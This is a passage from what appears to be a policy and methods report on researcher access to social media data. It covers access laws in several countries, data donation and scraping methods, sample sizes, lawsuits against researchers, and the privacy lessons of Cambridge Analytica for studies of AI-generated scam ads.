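No US federal law gives researchers a right to platform data. The main proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill. Under the version introduced in 2023, researchers at American universities and non-profits would send proposals to the National Science Foundation. If it approved a project, platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States would have to supply the data. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would write the privacy rules and punish companies that refused. The bill would also protect researchers and journalists from lawsuits for responsibly collecting public data.

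A law like that could make Meta hand over impression data by age. Boutopoulou notes that senators have reintroduced the bill, but Congress has not passed it. It will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

States have passed narrower laws. A 2022 California law required large platforms to report to the state how they moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that these duties probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them. New York has passed a similar law, which X has also challenged. Neither law would have helped test the scam claim, because the reports contain only the companies' own descriptions and totals.

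The California case may indicate how courts would treat a federal access law. The judges objected to making a company give its views on contested categories of speech. A record of which ad went to which account is a fact, so courts might uphold a law that required companies to share such records, but none has decided the point.

Lawsuits have revealed more internal evidence than legislation has. In an American civil case, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce points to a case that Arizona and other states brought against Meta in 2023, and argues that litigation has shown platforms often knew of harms linked to their products, including risks to children.

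This material is much better evidence of what a company knew than of which people saw which content. Lawyers ask for documents that help their case and judges keep many of them confidential, so the public sees only a selection. A settlement can also end a case before a trial makes more evidence public. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement of claims that it had harmed young users, subject to court approval.

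Discovery could in principle produce the exact records needed to test the scam claim. If scam victims sued Meta, for example, a statistician hired by their lawyers might receive the impression log and calculate the exposure ratio for the whole country. But the court would normally restrict her use of confidential data outside the case, so other researchers might learn only the result, or nothing at all.

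Congress can also demand records, which is how outside analysts obtained the Internet Research Agency's posts. But researchers cannot apply for this access. A committee acts only when enough of its members care about the subject, and it chooses which analysts see the data and what to publish.

### The visa policy and the lawsuit over it

Researchers from abroad have also had to worry about whether they can enter or stay in the United States. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials and others whom the government considered "complicit in censoring Americans". That December, according to Poynter (2026), news outlets reported that the State Department had told visa officers to check whether applicants had worked on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. The government also extended the policy to permanent residents,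 who could face deportation.

The State Department named five people it had sanctioned. They were former European commissioner Thierry Breton, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid, and Imran Ahmed. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, founded the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which produced the study of Medicare scam ads. An official said the list was "illustrative not exhaustive".

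The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued on 9 March 2026. Its lawyers argue that the policy punishes people for their opinions, is too vague for anyone to know what it forbids, and breaks the law on how agencies make policy. The Knight Institute, which represents the coalition, lists the filings on its page *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). Poynter's fact-checking network filed a brief on the same side, so both organizations are interested parties.

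The government replied that the policy is meant to deter foreign censorship of American speech, and that Rubio has a legitimate reason to refuse visas to people who try to suppress Americans' rights. At a hearing in May, its lawyer said the government had acted on the five people's conduct, not their words, because they had worked for or with foreign governments. The coalition's lawyer disputed that they worked for foreign governments. The government's argument is strongest for Breton, who held public office and oversaw the EU's digital rules, and is harder to apply to a university researcher who measures how often people see deepfakes.

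On 14 July 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violates the First Amendment because it targets only people who favour more moderation, and wrote that the government "presses its enforcement thumb against one side of the scale". He accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in keeping out foreign officials who censor Americans in the United States, but the policy also restricted academics and fact-checkers. The Knight Institute reports that some researchers had already stopped or narrowed their work, or avoided speaking about it in public.

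The ruling is provisional. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, and the two sides are still arguing over what the July order covers. The Knight Institute's list of filings includes no appeal. Foreign researchers who plan to work in the United States should take legal advice before travelling, because the policy could return if a higher court reverses the order.

### Other countries

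Brazilian law requires platforms to share data, but only for research about children. The Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, passed in 2025, gives academic, scientific and journalistic institutions free access to data for studies of how platforms' services affect young people. A Brazilian team studying scams against pensioners would not qualify.

Canada has proposed a broader right of access. Its Online Harms Act, which lapsed in early 2025, would have let a new regulator accredit researchers to use platforms' data. The government has since introduced a different bill, the Safe Social Media Act. Canadian researchers should check whether its final text includes a similar provision.

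Australia announced a "digital duty of care" in September 2026, after a review found that its online safety law had not kept up with changes online (Office of Impact Analysis, *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, 2026). A duty of care makes companies responsible for reducing harm, but outsiders can't check whether companies have done so without a separate right to data.

Researchers in most other countries must either rely on what the companies offer, usually the Meta Content Library but not TikTok's research API, or collect evidence themselves. NetLab UFRJ recommends common technical standards for access and stronger enforcement to narrow these regional gaps.

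An Indian team can apply for non-public data under the DSA, but not to find out how many Indian Muslims saw a hateful AI-generated image. The team could study whether similar images reach Muslims in Germany, but that would be a different study and would involve specially protected data on religion.

Researchers elsewhere can still learn something about the algorithm from EU data. In an invented example, scam ads aimed at all adults in Germany reach each older user 0.3 times a month and each younger user 0.2 times, a ratio of 1.5 that comes from delivery. Other scam ads, aimed only at over-65s, add another 0.3 for older users, which raises the exposure ratio to 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. If delivery works the same way in the United States but ads aimed only at over-65s add just 0.05, the American ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.2 = 1.75. The German data would correctly describe the algorithm's effect in both countries,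 but the German exposure ratio of 3 would be far too high for the United States. Even the algorithm's effect would carry over only if users' clicking habits and competition between advertisers were similar.

### The regimes compared

The table sets these routes beside the EU's. The entry for the American bill describes its 2023 version.

| Route | Who may apply | What data | Exposure by group? | Who decides | Penalty for refusal | Results so far |
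|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 40(12) | Independent researchers, including non-profits, who study a risk in the EU | Public posts and their totals | No | The platform | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | €40 million of X's fine concerned this duty; X has promised free access |
| EU, Article 40(4) | Researchers tied to a research organisation in any country, if the risk is in the EU | Non-public data | Yes, in principle | Regulator in the platform's home country | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | 49 applications by May 2026; no approvals by mid-September |
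| UK, researcher access | Undecided; the Act allows any independent researcher | Undecided | Possible | Ofcom or another body | Undecided; the Act allows fines and criminal offences | No regulations |
| UK, Ofcom's notices | Nobody; Ofcom acts for itself | Whatever Ofcom needs for its work | Only if Ofcom asks for it | Ofcom, subject to the courts | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover | High Court upheld the notices in October 2026 |
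| US, federal bill | Researchers at American universities and non-profits | Non-public data for approved projects | Yes, in principle | National Science Foundation | Action by the Federal Trade Commission | Not law |
| US, lawsuits and Congress | Nobody; the parties or the committee choose | Documents and records relevant to the case or inquiry | Sometimes | Judge or committee | Court sanctions or contempt proceedings | Internal documents on harm to children; the Internet Research Agency's posts |
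| Brazil, children's law | Academic, scientific and journalistic institutions | Data on how services affect young people | Possibly, for young people | Platforms, under the law's detailed rules | Fines | TikTok's research API is open to some Brazilian institutions |
| No access law | Whoever the company accepts | Mostly public posts | Rarely | The company | None | Access varies by company and country |

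## Collect evidence without the platform's help

Researchers who can't obtain a platform's records can collect their own without its approval. They can ask people to share copies of their data, record what appears on participants' screens, or copy public pages. The first two methods can show what each group saw, because the researchers know who the participants are. But few people take part, and platforms have sometimes shut such projects down or sued the people running them.

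### Data donation

Data donation relies on the right that the GDPR gives people to the data a company holds about them. The large platforms meet it by offering files to download, which users can then pass on to researchers. Americans can download similar files, and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has built several studies on them. A typical study runs as follows:

1. The researchers recruit people through a survey panel, ask their age and other traits, and find out which platforms they use.
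2. They explain what they will collect and offer a payment.
3. Each participant requests the file from the platform and downloads it when it is ready.
4. The participant opens the file in a tool such as Port, which runs on the participant's own device and extracts only the records the study needs.
5. The participant checks those records, deletes any they would rather keep private, and sends the rest.
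6. The researchers link the records to the survey answers, then look up each post or ad to label it.

The files cover unpaid posts as well as ads. Those that NORC received from Facebook users included timed records of the ads, videos and posts each person had viewed. But TikTok typically supplies three months of viewing history and Instagram only seven days, according to *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (Wedel and Ohme, 2026). Many entries are just web addresses, so researchers can't tell whether a scam ad was AI-generated if Meta has removed it by the time they look it up. Platforms can also change the file format without warning. Facebook did so during Wedel and Ohme's second round, and they lost an unknown number of donations.

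Most people asked to donate their platform data do not. Wedel and Ohme offered German internet users €5 for a first platform's data and €3 for each further one. Of 2,318 people who used at least one of four platforms, 12.8 percent donated something. Rates for individual platforms ranged from 5.8 percent of TikTok users to 8.2 percent of Instagram users. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, found that about 80 percent of more than 900 German Facebook users were willing to donate, but only about a third of those succeeded in doing so.

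Studies that ask for a second donation lose more participants. Six months after the first donation, 68 percent of Wedel and Ohme's donors did not donate again, and the people who returned for the second survey were older on average. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, review evidence that people who trust researchers are more likely to donate, and that the traits that predict donation differ by platform. A difference between TikTok users and Facebook users could therefore come from who donated on each platform.

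In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 425 of 767 people donated their history from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The donors differed very little from the other 342 in age, gender, race and use of ChatGPT. But all 767 were established ChatGPT users whom the researchers had already studied, so the people least willing to share data had probably dropped out before the comparison.

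### Extensions, tracking panels and phone capture

A browser extension is a small program that a volunteer adds to a web browser. It copies each post or ad the page displays and sends the copy to the researchers. They also ask for the volunteer's age and other traits in a short survey. The main advantage over data donation is that the researchers keep the ad itself, even if the platform later deletes it. The main drawback is that an extension records nothing in phone apps, where people do much of their scrolling. Volunteers usually hear about an extension through publicity, so researchers can't calculate a refusal rate because they don't know how many people ignored the invitation.

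Rutgers University built an extension, the *Social AI Feed Detector*, to measure how much AI-generated content appears in people's X and LinkedIn feeds, but does not appear to have published results. The detection company Pangram Labs reported in July that LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts its commercial extension had scanned on five platforms, but 62 percent of those it flagged as AI-generated (PPC Land, 2026). A LinkedIn post was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to be flagged as a post on the other four. The flags come from Pangram's own detector, and people who install an AI detector are an unusual sample. The comparison is between platforms, so it can't show whether older users saw more of this content than younger ones.

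Market research firms run panels whose members agree to let an app log their browsing. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) uses one month of these logs, which the Pew Research Center bought. The team started with 1,254 panel members who had answered a Pew survey in November 2023. By March 2025, 1,102 were still in the tracking panel, 992 agreed to share individual records, and 900 were active that month. The study therefore lost 28 percent of a group that had already accepted tracking.

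The logs contained web addresses, so Pew's researchers had to download about a million pages themselves in April. They could not retrieve images, video, pages behind a login or anything in an app. A log like this would miss nearly every scam ad in a Facebook feed.

Phone screen capture fills that gap. In Stanford University's Human Screenome Project, software on participants' Android phones took a screenshot every five seconds while the screen was on, or 720 per hour of use. The screenshots show both ads and unpaid posts in any app, but they can miss an ad that someone scrolls past in two seconds. They also show bank balances and private messages, including messages from people who never agreed to take part.

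That degree of intrusion probably discourages the people a study of exposure most needs to include. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025), an account of building such a research panel, warns that clearer explanations of the tracking may lead fewer people to join, especially those who care most about privacy. Hiding the details would raise participation but break data protection law.

### Scraping public pages

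Scraping needs no participants. Researchers choose search terms or accounts, and a program opens the public pages at set times and saves the posts with their view and like counts. If the program returns to the same pages every day, the researchers also learn roughly when any posts disappeared.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* used this approach to search for the same topics in Spain, Germany and Poland. AI imagery appeared in about a quarter of the top TikTok results and about 5 percent of those on Instagram. For the hashtag about the Pope, the share reached 53 percent in one Polish collection. The Spanish figure was lower, perhaps because *papa* also means "dad" and the search returned videos about fathers.

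These percentages describe what a person would find by searching for those words, but people don't find scam ads by searching. Scraping can supply the content and the dates of removals, but not how much each group was exposed to the content.

### What studies of real feeds have found

The largest recent difference between groups comes from donated Facebook data. In *New NORC Study Reveals Social Media Users’ Exposure to Food & Beverage Marketing*, Emery (2025) reports that Black adults saw about 17 food and drink ads a day, while adults of other backgrounds saw about five. People in households earning under $30,000 saw 12, and those in richer households saw four to six. Adults aged 50 or over saw the fewest. These averages cover only people who saw at least one such ad, so they are not rates for all users. They also don't show whether advertisers or Facebook's algorithm chose these audiences.

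The published summary omits the number of donors. In an early round, NORC asked 1,100 panel members for their Facebook and Instagram data, and about 200 sent it. If the food study used a group of that size, about 120 of them would have seen food ads, and perhaps 15 of those would have been Black. One person who saw 100 food ads a day would then raise the average for Black adults by almost seven ads a day. Such heavy viewers seem to exist, because Facebook users as a whole saw about five food ads a day on average, while the median user saw two. The difference may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

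*Online Sports Betting Hits Social Feeds* (Barari, Kresovich and Emery, 2026), a later NORC study of gambling posts and ads, found the same concentration. The researchers asked 2,557 Americans with suitable accounts to donate their data. Of these, 831 agreed and 363, or 14 percent of those asked, completed the process. Over one week, about a third of the donors saw gambling content, and a tenth saw about half of it. Gambling content reached 49 percent of users on TikTok, 27 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The published results compare platforms and types of post but are not broken down by age or race.

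Labelling gambling posts was easier than labelling synthetic content would be. NORC identified the posts with nearly 200 keyword rules and checked the rules on 200 items. No list of words could separate an AI-generated scam from a human-made one, because both can use the same sales pitch.

Browsing logs have also shown differences between groups, though usually small ones. *Exposed* (2025) compared how often Americans of different ages and races encountered tracking software on the websites they visited. Asian users encountered nearly every kind less often. But demographic traits together explained less than 8 percent of the variation between people, and individual browsing habits mattered far more.

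No published study seems to have used people's real feeds to compare demographic groups' exposure to AI-generated content. Pew's study comes closest. Chapekis and colleagues found that 58 percent of their 900 panel members made at least one Google search that produced an AI-written summary, but they reported this figure only for the sample as a whole. They did compare groups' visits to pages that *mention* AI, and found no major differences by age, education or gender. Those pages include news stories about Nvidia's share price, so the comparison doesn't show who sees synthetic content.

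### How many people a study needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether older people are more likely than younger people to see at least one synthetic scam ad in a week. She expects the true figures to be 4 percent and 2 percent. The usual formula for the number of people she needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent when no difference exists, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a true difference of this size, at 80 percent. With shares of 0.04 and 0.02, the part in square brackets is 0.058, and the formula gives about 1,140 people per group.

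If the ads were ten times rarer, with shares of 0.4 and 0.2 percent, she would need about 11,700 per group. The ratio between the groups would still be 2, but the gap she has to detect would be a tenth as wide, and the formula divides by the square of that gap.

At NORC's rate of 14 percent, finding 1,140 donors over 65 and as many younger ones would mean inviting about 8,000 eligible people from each group. Finding 11,700 per group would mean inviting more than 80,000 from each. If NORC's 363 donors had divided evenly into two groups, and 2 percent of one group had seen the ads, the study could have reliably detected a difference only if about 8.5 percent or more of the other group had seen them.

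Small minorities make this harder. If a minority makes up 5 percent of the population, a random sample would need about 22,800 donors to include 1,140 of its members. Recruiting extra members of the majority barely helps. Even if the researcher knew that the majority's figure was exactly 2 percent, she would still need about 750 people from the minority to detect a figure of 4 percent.

Collecting data over a longer period can reduce the number of people needed. If ads reach people at random, weekly shares of 4 and 2 percent become about 39 and 22 percent over twelve weeks, and 110 people per group would be enough. TikTok's three months of history would make that feasible. But the NORC findings suggest that exposure is concentrated, and if the same few people see the scams every week, twelve weeks of data add little to what one week shows.

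A detector's false alarms distort this measure even more than a rate. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day sees 1,400 in a week, and a detector with 98 percent specificity would wrongly flag about 28 of them, so nearly everyone in both groups would appear to have seen synthetic content.

A larger sample also cannot correct for who takes part. Suppose 4 percent of older people see a synthetic scam in a week, but those who do are half as likely to donate, perhaps because they find the process confusing. About 2 percent of the older donors would then have seen one, the same as among younger people, and her data would show no difference however many people she recruited.

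### Legal action against researchers

Data donation carries the least legal risk because users share a copy of data they are entitled to have. Platforms' terms of service often forbid collecting material through extensions or scraping.

In 2020, Cybersecurity for Democracy, then based at New York University, released a browser extension called Ad Observer. Thousands of volunteers used it to send in the political ads they saw on Facebook, with Facebook's explanation of why each ad was shown to them. The group published the results as the Ad Observatory. Facebook told the group to stop collecting the data in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election. In August 2021 the company disabled the Facebook accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and other members of the team, which also ended their access to CrowdTangle and the Ad Library's data.

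Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The researchers replied that they collected no private information about users, and that the people Facebook meant were advertisers, whose names appear on their ads. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and recommended the extension. A senior Commission official then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. That letter removed Facebook's strongest argument, but the company could still decide who could have an account.

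AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, ran a similar project on Instagram. About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded their feeds, and the first analysis suggested that pictures of people showing bare skin were more likely to appear. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms and might also break the GDPR, because the feeds contained other people's posts. AlgorithmWatch answered that its software deleted those people's data on arrival. It ended the project in July and erased what it had collected, saying it could not risk a lawsuit against a company of that size. Facebook denied having threatened to sue. No court heard either dispute, so the privacy argument remains untested.

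In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had scraped posts for reports on hate speech and misinformation. X argued that the scraping broke its terms of service and that the group was running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. At a hearing, X's lawyer said the lost revenue could be tens of millions of dollars, Courthouse News reported. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

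Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. He wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", according to Kolodny in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X appealed. Three civil liberties groups, the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute, supported the Center in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024). The Knight Institute had already argued in the lower court that a company should not be able to use its terms of service to recover money it lost because of criticism. The reasoning matters for any study of scam ads, since a finding that a platform shows them mostly to pensioners could also drive away advertisers.

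The appeal court had heard the case by the start of October 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the Center could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. A decision against X would protect researchers in the western states the court covers, and judges elsewhere could choose to follow it.

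A platform's lawsuit can do a lot of damage even if the platform doesn't win, because few university departments could spend millions of dollars on a legal dispute. X also sued Media Matters, an American watchdog group that had reported on big brands' ads appearing beside pro-Nazi posts, and it brought cases in Ireland and Singapore as well as the United States. In December 2025 an appeal court lifted an order that had blocked the foreign cases, because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for the order. The group says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

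American courts have been fairly tolerant of scraping that needs no login. In 2022 the same appeal court found, in a case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, that scraping public pages probably does not break the federal anti-hacking law. hiQ still lost in the end because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2024 a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit another data company, Bright Data, from scraping public pages while logged out. Scraping without an account is therefore legally safer for researchers, but they will see much less of Facebook or Instagram.

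The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that shields researchers from lawsuits and account bans if they meet certain conditions. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to add one to its terms, covering journalism and research that inform the public and protect users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt it. The stalled American bill and the British taskforce's plans both include legal protection of this kind. In the EU, the Commission has treated X's ban on scraping as a breach of the DSA.

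Companies have a serious objection to a broad safe harbour, which is that anyone can claim a good purpose. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a university researcher who had told Facebook he was doing research used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million users, most of whom had never taken it, and passed the data to a political consultancy. A workable rule would have to depend on how researchers collect and store data and whether they pass it on. Ad Observer would probably have met that test, because its code was public and outsiders had checked it.

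## Protect users and limit misuse of the data

Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that opponents of giving platform data to researchers often cite, got its data through a tool open to any app developer. Facebook refused the one request that gave research as a reason.

### What Cambridge Analytica exploited

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan was a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge with a Facebook app registered for his laboratory. The first version of Facebook's Graph API, its interface for developers, let an app collect profile data from people who logged in to it and from their Facebook friends, even if those friends had never used it. That April Facebook announced that it would end access to friends' data but gave existing apps another year. The extra year made Kogan an appealing partner for Cambridge Analytica, according to Phillips in *Opinion of the Commission*, the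 US Federal Trade Commission's ruling on the case.

In May Kogan asked Facebook for longer-lasting permissions, which he said were for research. Facebook refused but left the app running, according to the ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator. A month later Kogan's new company signed a contract to supply Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate with personality scores for American voters. He converted the laboratory's app, and a survey firm paid Americans a few dollars each to use it. At first, half of them refused to share their Facebook data, so the app's developers added a promise not to download their names "or any other identifiable information". The app then collected their Facebook ID numbers, which link directly to their profiles.

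Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app, and through them Kogan obtained data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook's figure of up to 87 million is worldwide. Kogan's model predicted personality from the pages people had liked. He and the consultancy then matched about 30 million profiles to voter records by name, birth date and location.

The case is weak evidence against vetted research, but it shows two ways vetting can fail. Kogan was an academic who had already worked with Facebook on aggregated data, so he would have passed a check of his academic affiliation. Promises to delete data are also hard to enforce. In April 2017 the consultancy's chief executive, Alexander Nix, certified that all the data was gone, but the ICO found that staff were unsure whether the deletion had worked.

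### Identifying people from what they saw

Kogan's data included names. An impression log can identify people even without names, because few people see the same items at the same times.

If five ads each independently reached one in 50 of Germany's roughly 70 million adults, about 1.4 million people would have seen the first ad, 28,000 the first two, 560 the first three and 11 the first four. Probably at most one person would have seen all five. Real audiences overlap more, since someone who sees one fishing ad tends to see others, but a record of when each ad was seen would narrow the search again. A colleague who had looked over someone's shoulder, or a company that logged who clicked on its ads, might know enough to find that person's record. The rest of the record could then reveal that the person was shown ads for debt advice or an HIV clinic.

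In *De-anonymizing Web Browsing Data with Social Networks* (2017), Jessica Su, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested a similar attack on nearly 400 volunteers. They compared the links in each volunteer's browsing history with the links that would have appeared in different Twitter users' feeds, which they worked out from public information about who followed whom. They correctly identified more than 70 percent of the volunteers.

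The risk depends heavily on how researchers sample the log. The invented request for scam data specified 10,000 ad impressions per age band, drawn at random and without any user's identity. Such a sample would rarely contain more than one impression from the same person, and if it did, nothing would link them. A sample of 1,000 people's complete histories would be far more dangerous. Researchers need histories to answer some questions, such as whether people see more scams after clicking on one, but not to calculate the exposure ratio.

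### Minorities and inferred traits

A researcher who infers which users are Muslim may create the first list of them. If it leaks, it can harm the people on it, including those she has wrongly labelled. Cambridge Analytica's affiliate built scores in a similar way, grouping Americans partly by whether they had liked pages such as "gay rights" or "the Bible".

Removing names protects minorities less than it protects others. If four Muslim families live in a village, a table showing that every Muslim there saw a certain video reveals something about each of them. A study can also harm a group without identifying any of its members. Reporting that recent immigrants often click on fake visa offers could attract more scammers to them and encourage prejudice.

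The GDPR forbids the use of special categories of data, such as religion, unless an exception applies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidance on research in April 2026. EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) treat sensitive information that researchers infer from other data as sensitive too, so guessing religion from a surname does not avoid the rule. Three exceptions matter most here:

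- **Explicit consent.** This suits data donation, because the researchers are in contact with each participant. They could not ask everyone in an impression log.
- **Data that people have "manifestly made public".** The person must have clearly chosen to publish the information, as politicians do with their opinions. A photo that a friend posted would not count. People who were merely shown a video have published nothing, so the exception can cover those who post but hardly ever those who watch.
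- **EU or national law that permits research.** The EDPB lists laws that are meant to do this in countries including Germany, France and Denmark, but has not assessed them.

When researchers request non-public data under the DSA, a regulator's request legally obliges the platform to share it, according to the European Commission's delegated act. The act also provides an exception that allows the platform to share sensitive data. The researchers still need their own legal basis for using the data and their own exception for any sensitive data.

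The scam study avoids these rules because it concerns age, but privacy law may still limit the age data available. The EDPB's final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (September 2026) advise platforms not to estimate or verify a user's age and store the result permanently solely to meet the DSA's duty to protect children. A researcher may therefore have to rely on the ages users declared, with the errors already described.

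### Does the DSA conflict with the GDPR?

TikTok has argued that easing its safeguards for researchers would put the DSA and the GDPR "in direct tension", according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026). A public video or comment is still personal data, so a platform may break the GDPR by sharing too much or the DSA by sharing too little. Both laws carry fines based on worldwide turnover.

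The delegated act largely answers this argument for non-public data, but the case against TikTok concerns public data, which the act does not cover. The board's final guidelines on the two laws also have no section on researchers' access. According to *Bridging frameworks operationalizing the DSA while maintaining GDPR compliance*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the guidelines' general principle is that the DSA does not override the GDPR and companies must comply with both. TikTok can reasonably reply that this principle doesn't settle how many comments it may release.

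The board's draft guidance on research is more useful to researchers because it presumes that reusing personal data for genuine research is compatible with the purpose for which a company collected it. The company still needs a legal basis, and there must be safeguards. The draft also allows researchers to refuse a deletion request if deleting the data would seriously impair their study. TikTok's rule that researchers must delete any video it no longer shows is therefore sometimes stricter than the GDPR.

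Researchers also accuse the companies of inconsistency. Katrin Weller of GESIS said in the talk summarised by Bruns that platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to customers. The criticism fits X, which sells posts through its API. It fits Meta less well, because advertisers mainly buy the chance to reach a group of people and don't receive a record of what each person saw.

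TikTok's argument has some merit for comments by private individuals, but it doesn't justify restrictions that protect nobody's privacy, such as a daily request limit that only delays researchers' access to the same videos.

### How wider access could help bad actors

Anyone who knows which signals a recommender system rewards can fake them. X published its recommender's code on 31 March 2023, and readers soon noticed that blocks, mutes and reports lowered an account's standing. The CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, recorded that groups of accounts had exploited this in March and April to suppress other accounts. The code had been public for only one day in March, so some attackers had probably found the weakness without it. Publishing the code exposed the weakness to more people, but it also let outsiders see that X needed to fix it.

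A researcher can test the scam claim with average predicted responses by age band and does not need the code. From these averages, a scammer could learn that older people are expected to click, but not how to raise the prediction for a particular ad.

**Learning which groups respond to what.** A study might reveal that widowed men over 70 respond especially well to fake investment offers. But Meta already reports an ad's results to its advertiser by age, sex and place, so a scammer can run several versions of an ad and keep the one that works best on pensioners. Meta's click prediction already automates some of this process.

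The risk is greater for sensitive traits. The DSA bars online platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with special categories of personal data, so advertisers can't simply choose to target Muslims or gay men. A detailed table of how those groups respond to different messages would give advertisers information that the platform's advertising tools should not provide.

They could still try data brokers. The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica's affiliate held about 500 commercial data points on each of 160 million Americans and about 570 Facebook likes for each of 30 million. The business depended heavily on data that anyone with enough money could buy. Its analysts mostly used standard, freely available software, and some staff doubted their own results. The ICO thought the models were probably much less accurate for people outside the data used to build them. It could not establish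 which parts of Kogan's data any campaign had used.

**Learning how to evade detection.** Published tests already show that detectors often miss photographs with small AI edits. A scammer can also upload an ad to see whether the platform removes it, but he may lose an account each time it does. If he had the platform's score for every ad and the threshold for removal, he could adjust an ad until it passed. The AI labels and detector scores in the invented request are therefore among its most sensitive items, even though they reveal little about any user.

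There seems to be no public case of scammers using data that a platform gave to researchers. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a case would be hard to spot and few researchers have had detector scores that could leak.

**Posing as a researcher.** Kogan is the closest precedent, although he didn't get his data through a research programme. The DSA's procedure for non-public data has no record of abuse because regulators had not approved any application by mid-September 2026. An impostor who only wanted to sell products could get data faster from a broker than through an 80-day review. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to know what particular soldiers or judges had watched would have more reason to try. The European Commission's rules let a regulator take extra time when sharing the data might endanger the EU's security.

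### What each safeguard costs

**Vetting** screens out obvious impostors. In Kogan's case, checking his funding would have been more useful than checking his employment, because Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate spent over $500,000 on his project, though he might have concealed this. Vetting also delays honest researchers and excludes some of them. A journalist investigating scam ads can't become a vetted researcher without joining a research organisation, and the scammers may have changed tactics by the time a team is approved.

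**Minimising and aggregating the data** hardly weakens the basic test, since the exposure ratio needs only totals. But it prevents the researcher from investigating unexpected patterns that require other data. If she suspects that scams mostly reach people with old phones but didn't ask for phone models, she has to apply again.

Platforms and statistical agencies also often hide small counts, which can bias a comparison. Suppose synthetic scam ads make 600 impressions on older people and 320 on younger people, spread evenly over 40 districts, so that each district has 15 impressions for the older group and 8 for the younger. If the platform hides every count below 10, the published tables will contain all 600 of the older group's impressions and none of the younger group's. A researcher who reads the blanks as zeros will conclude that only older people saw the ads. To avoid this error, she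 should ask for national totals separately.

**Secure environments** avoid the problem that Nix's certificate exposed, because the data never leaves the environment and so doesn't have to be deleted from anyone's laptop. But researchers must install any detector there, and may be unable to bring in other data, such as a bank's records of losses to scams. Having an independent operator run the environment would keep Meta from logging its critics' work. The intermediary that Britain's taskforce proposed could help manage such access, according to Gardener.

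In **output checks**, a reviewer makes sure that each table doesn't identify anyone before it leaves the environment. This typically adds a delay and removes small groups from the results. It could also let the reviewer block embarrassing findings, so the reviewer should be independent of the platform and able to object only on privacy grounds.

**Delayed release** makes information about detection less useful to scammers, who need to know the current threshold. Delaying all results would do harm, because a finding that deepfakes disproportionately reached one party's voters is much less useful after the election. Researchers can publish the exposure ratio at once and hold back the details of how ads evaded detection until the platform has had time to respond.

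**Penalties** discourage misuse but can't recover copied data. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle with the Federal Trade Commission, and the ICO fined it £500,000. Nix was banned from running companies for seven years. Cambridge Analytica's affiliate paid only £18,000, for ignoring an order from the regulator. By then, Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy. Large fines would deter universities more than a company that can close and start again under another name, but university lawyers may refuse to sign an agreement that makes the institution liable for every mistake. The EDPB suggests a contract that specifically forbids re-identifying people, which is easier for an honest team to accept.

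### The cost of statistical noise

Even totals can reveal information about one person. Suppose a platform publishes how many people in a town saw an ad for a cancer clinic, and how many of them had joined the platform before 1 March. If only one user in the town joined later, subtracting the second figure from the first reveals whether she saw the ad.

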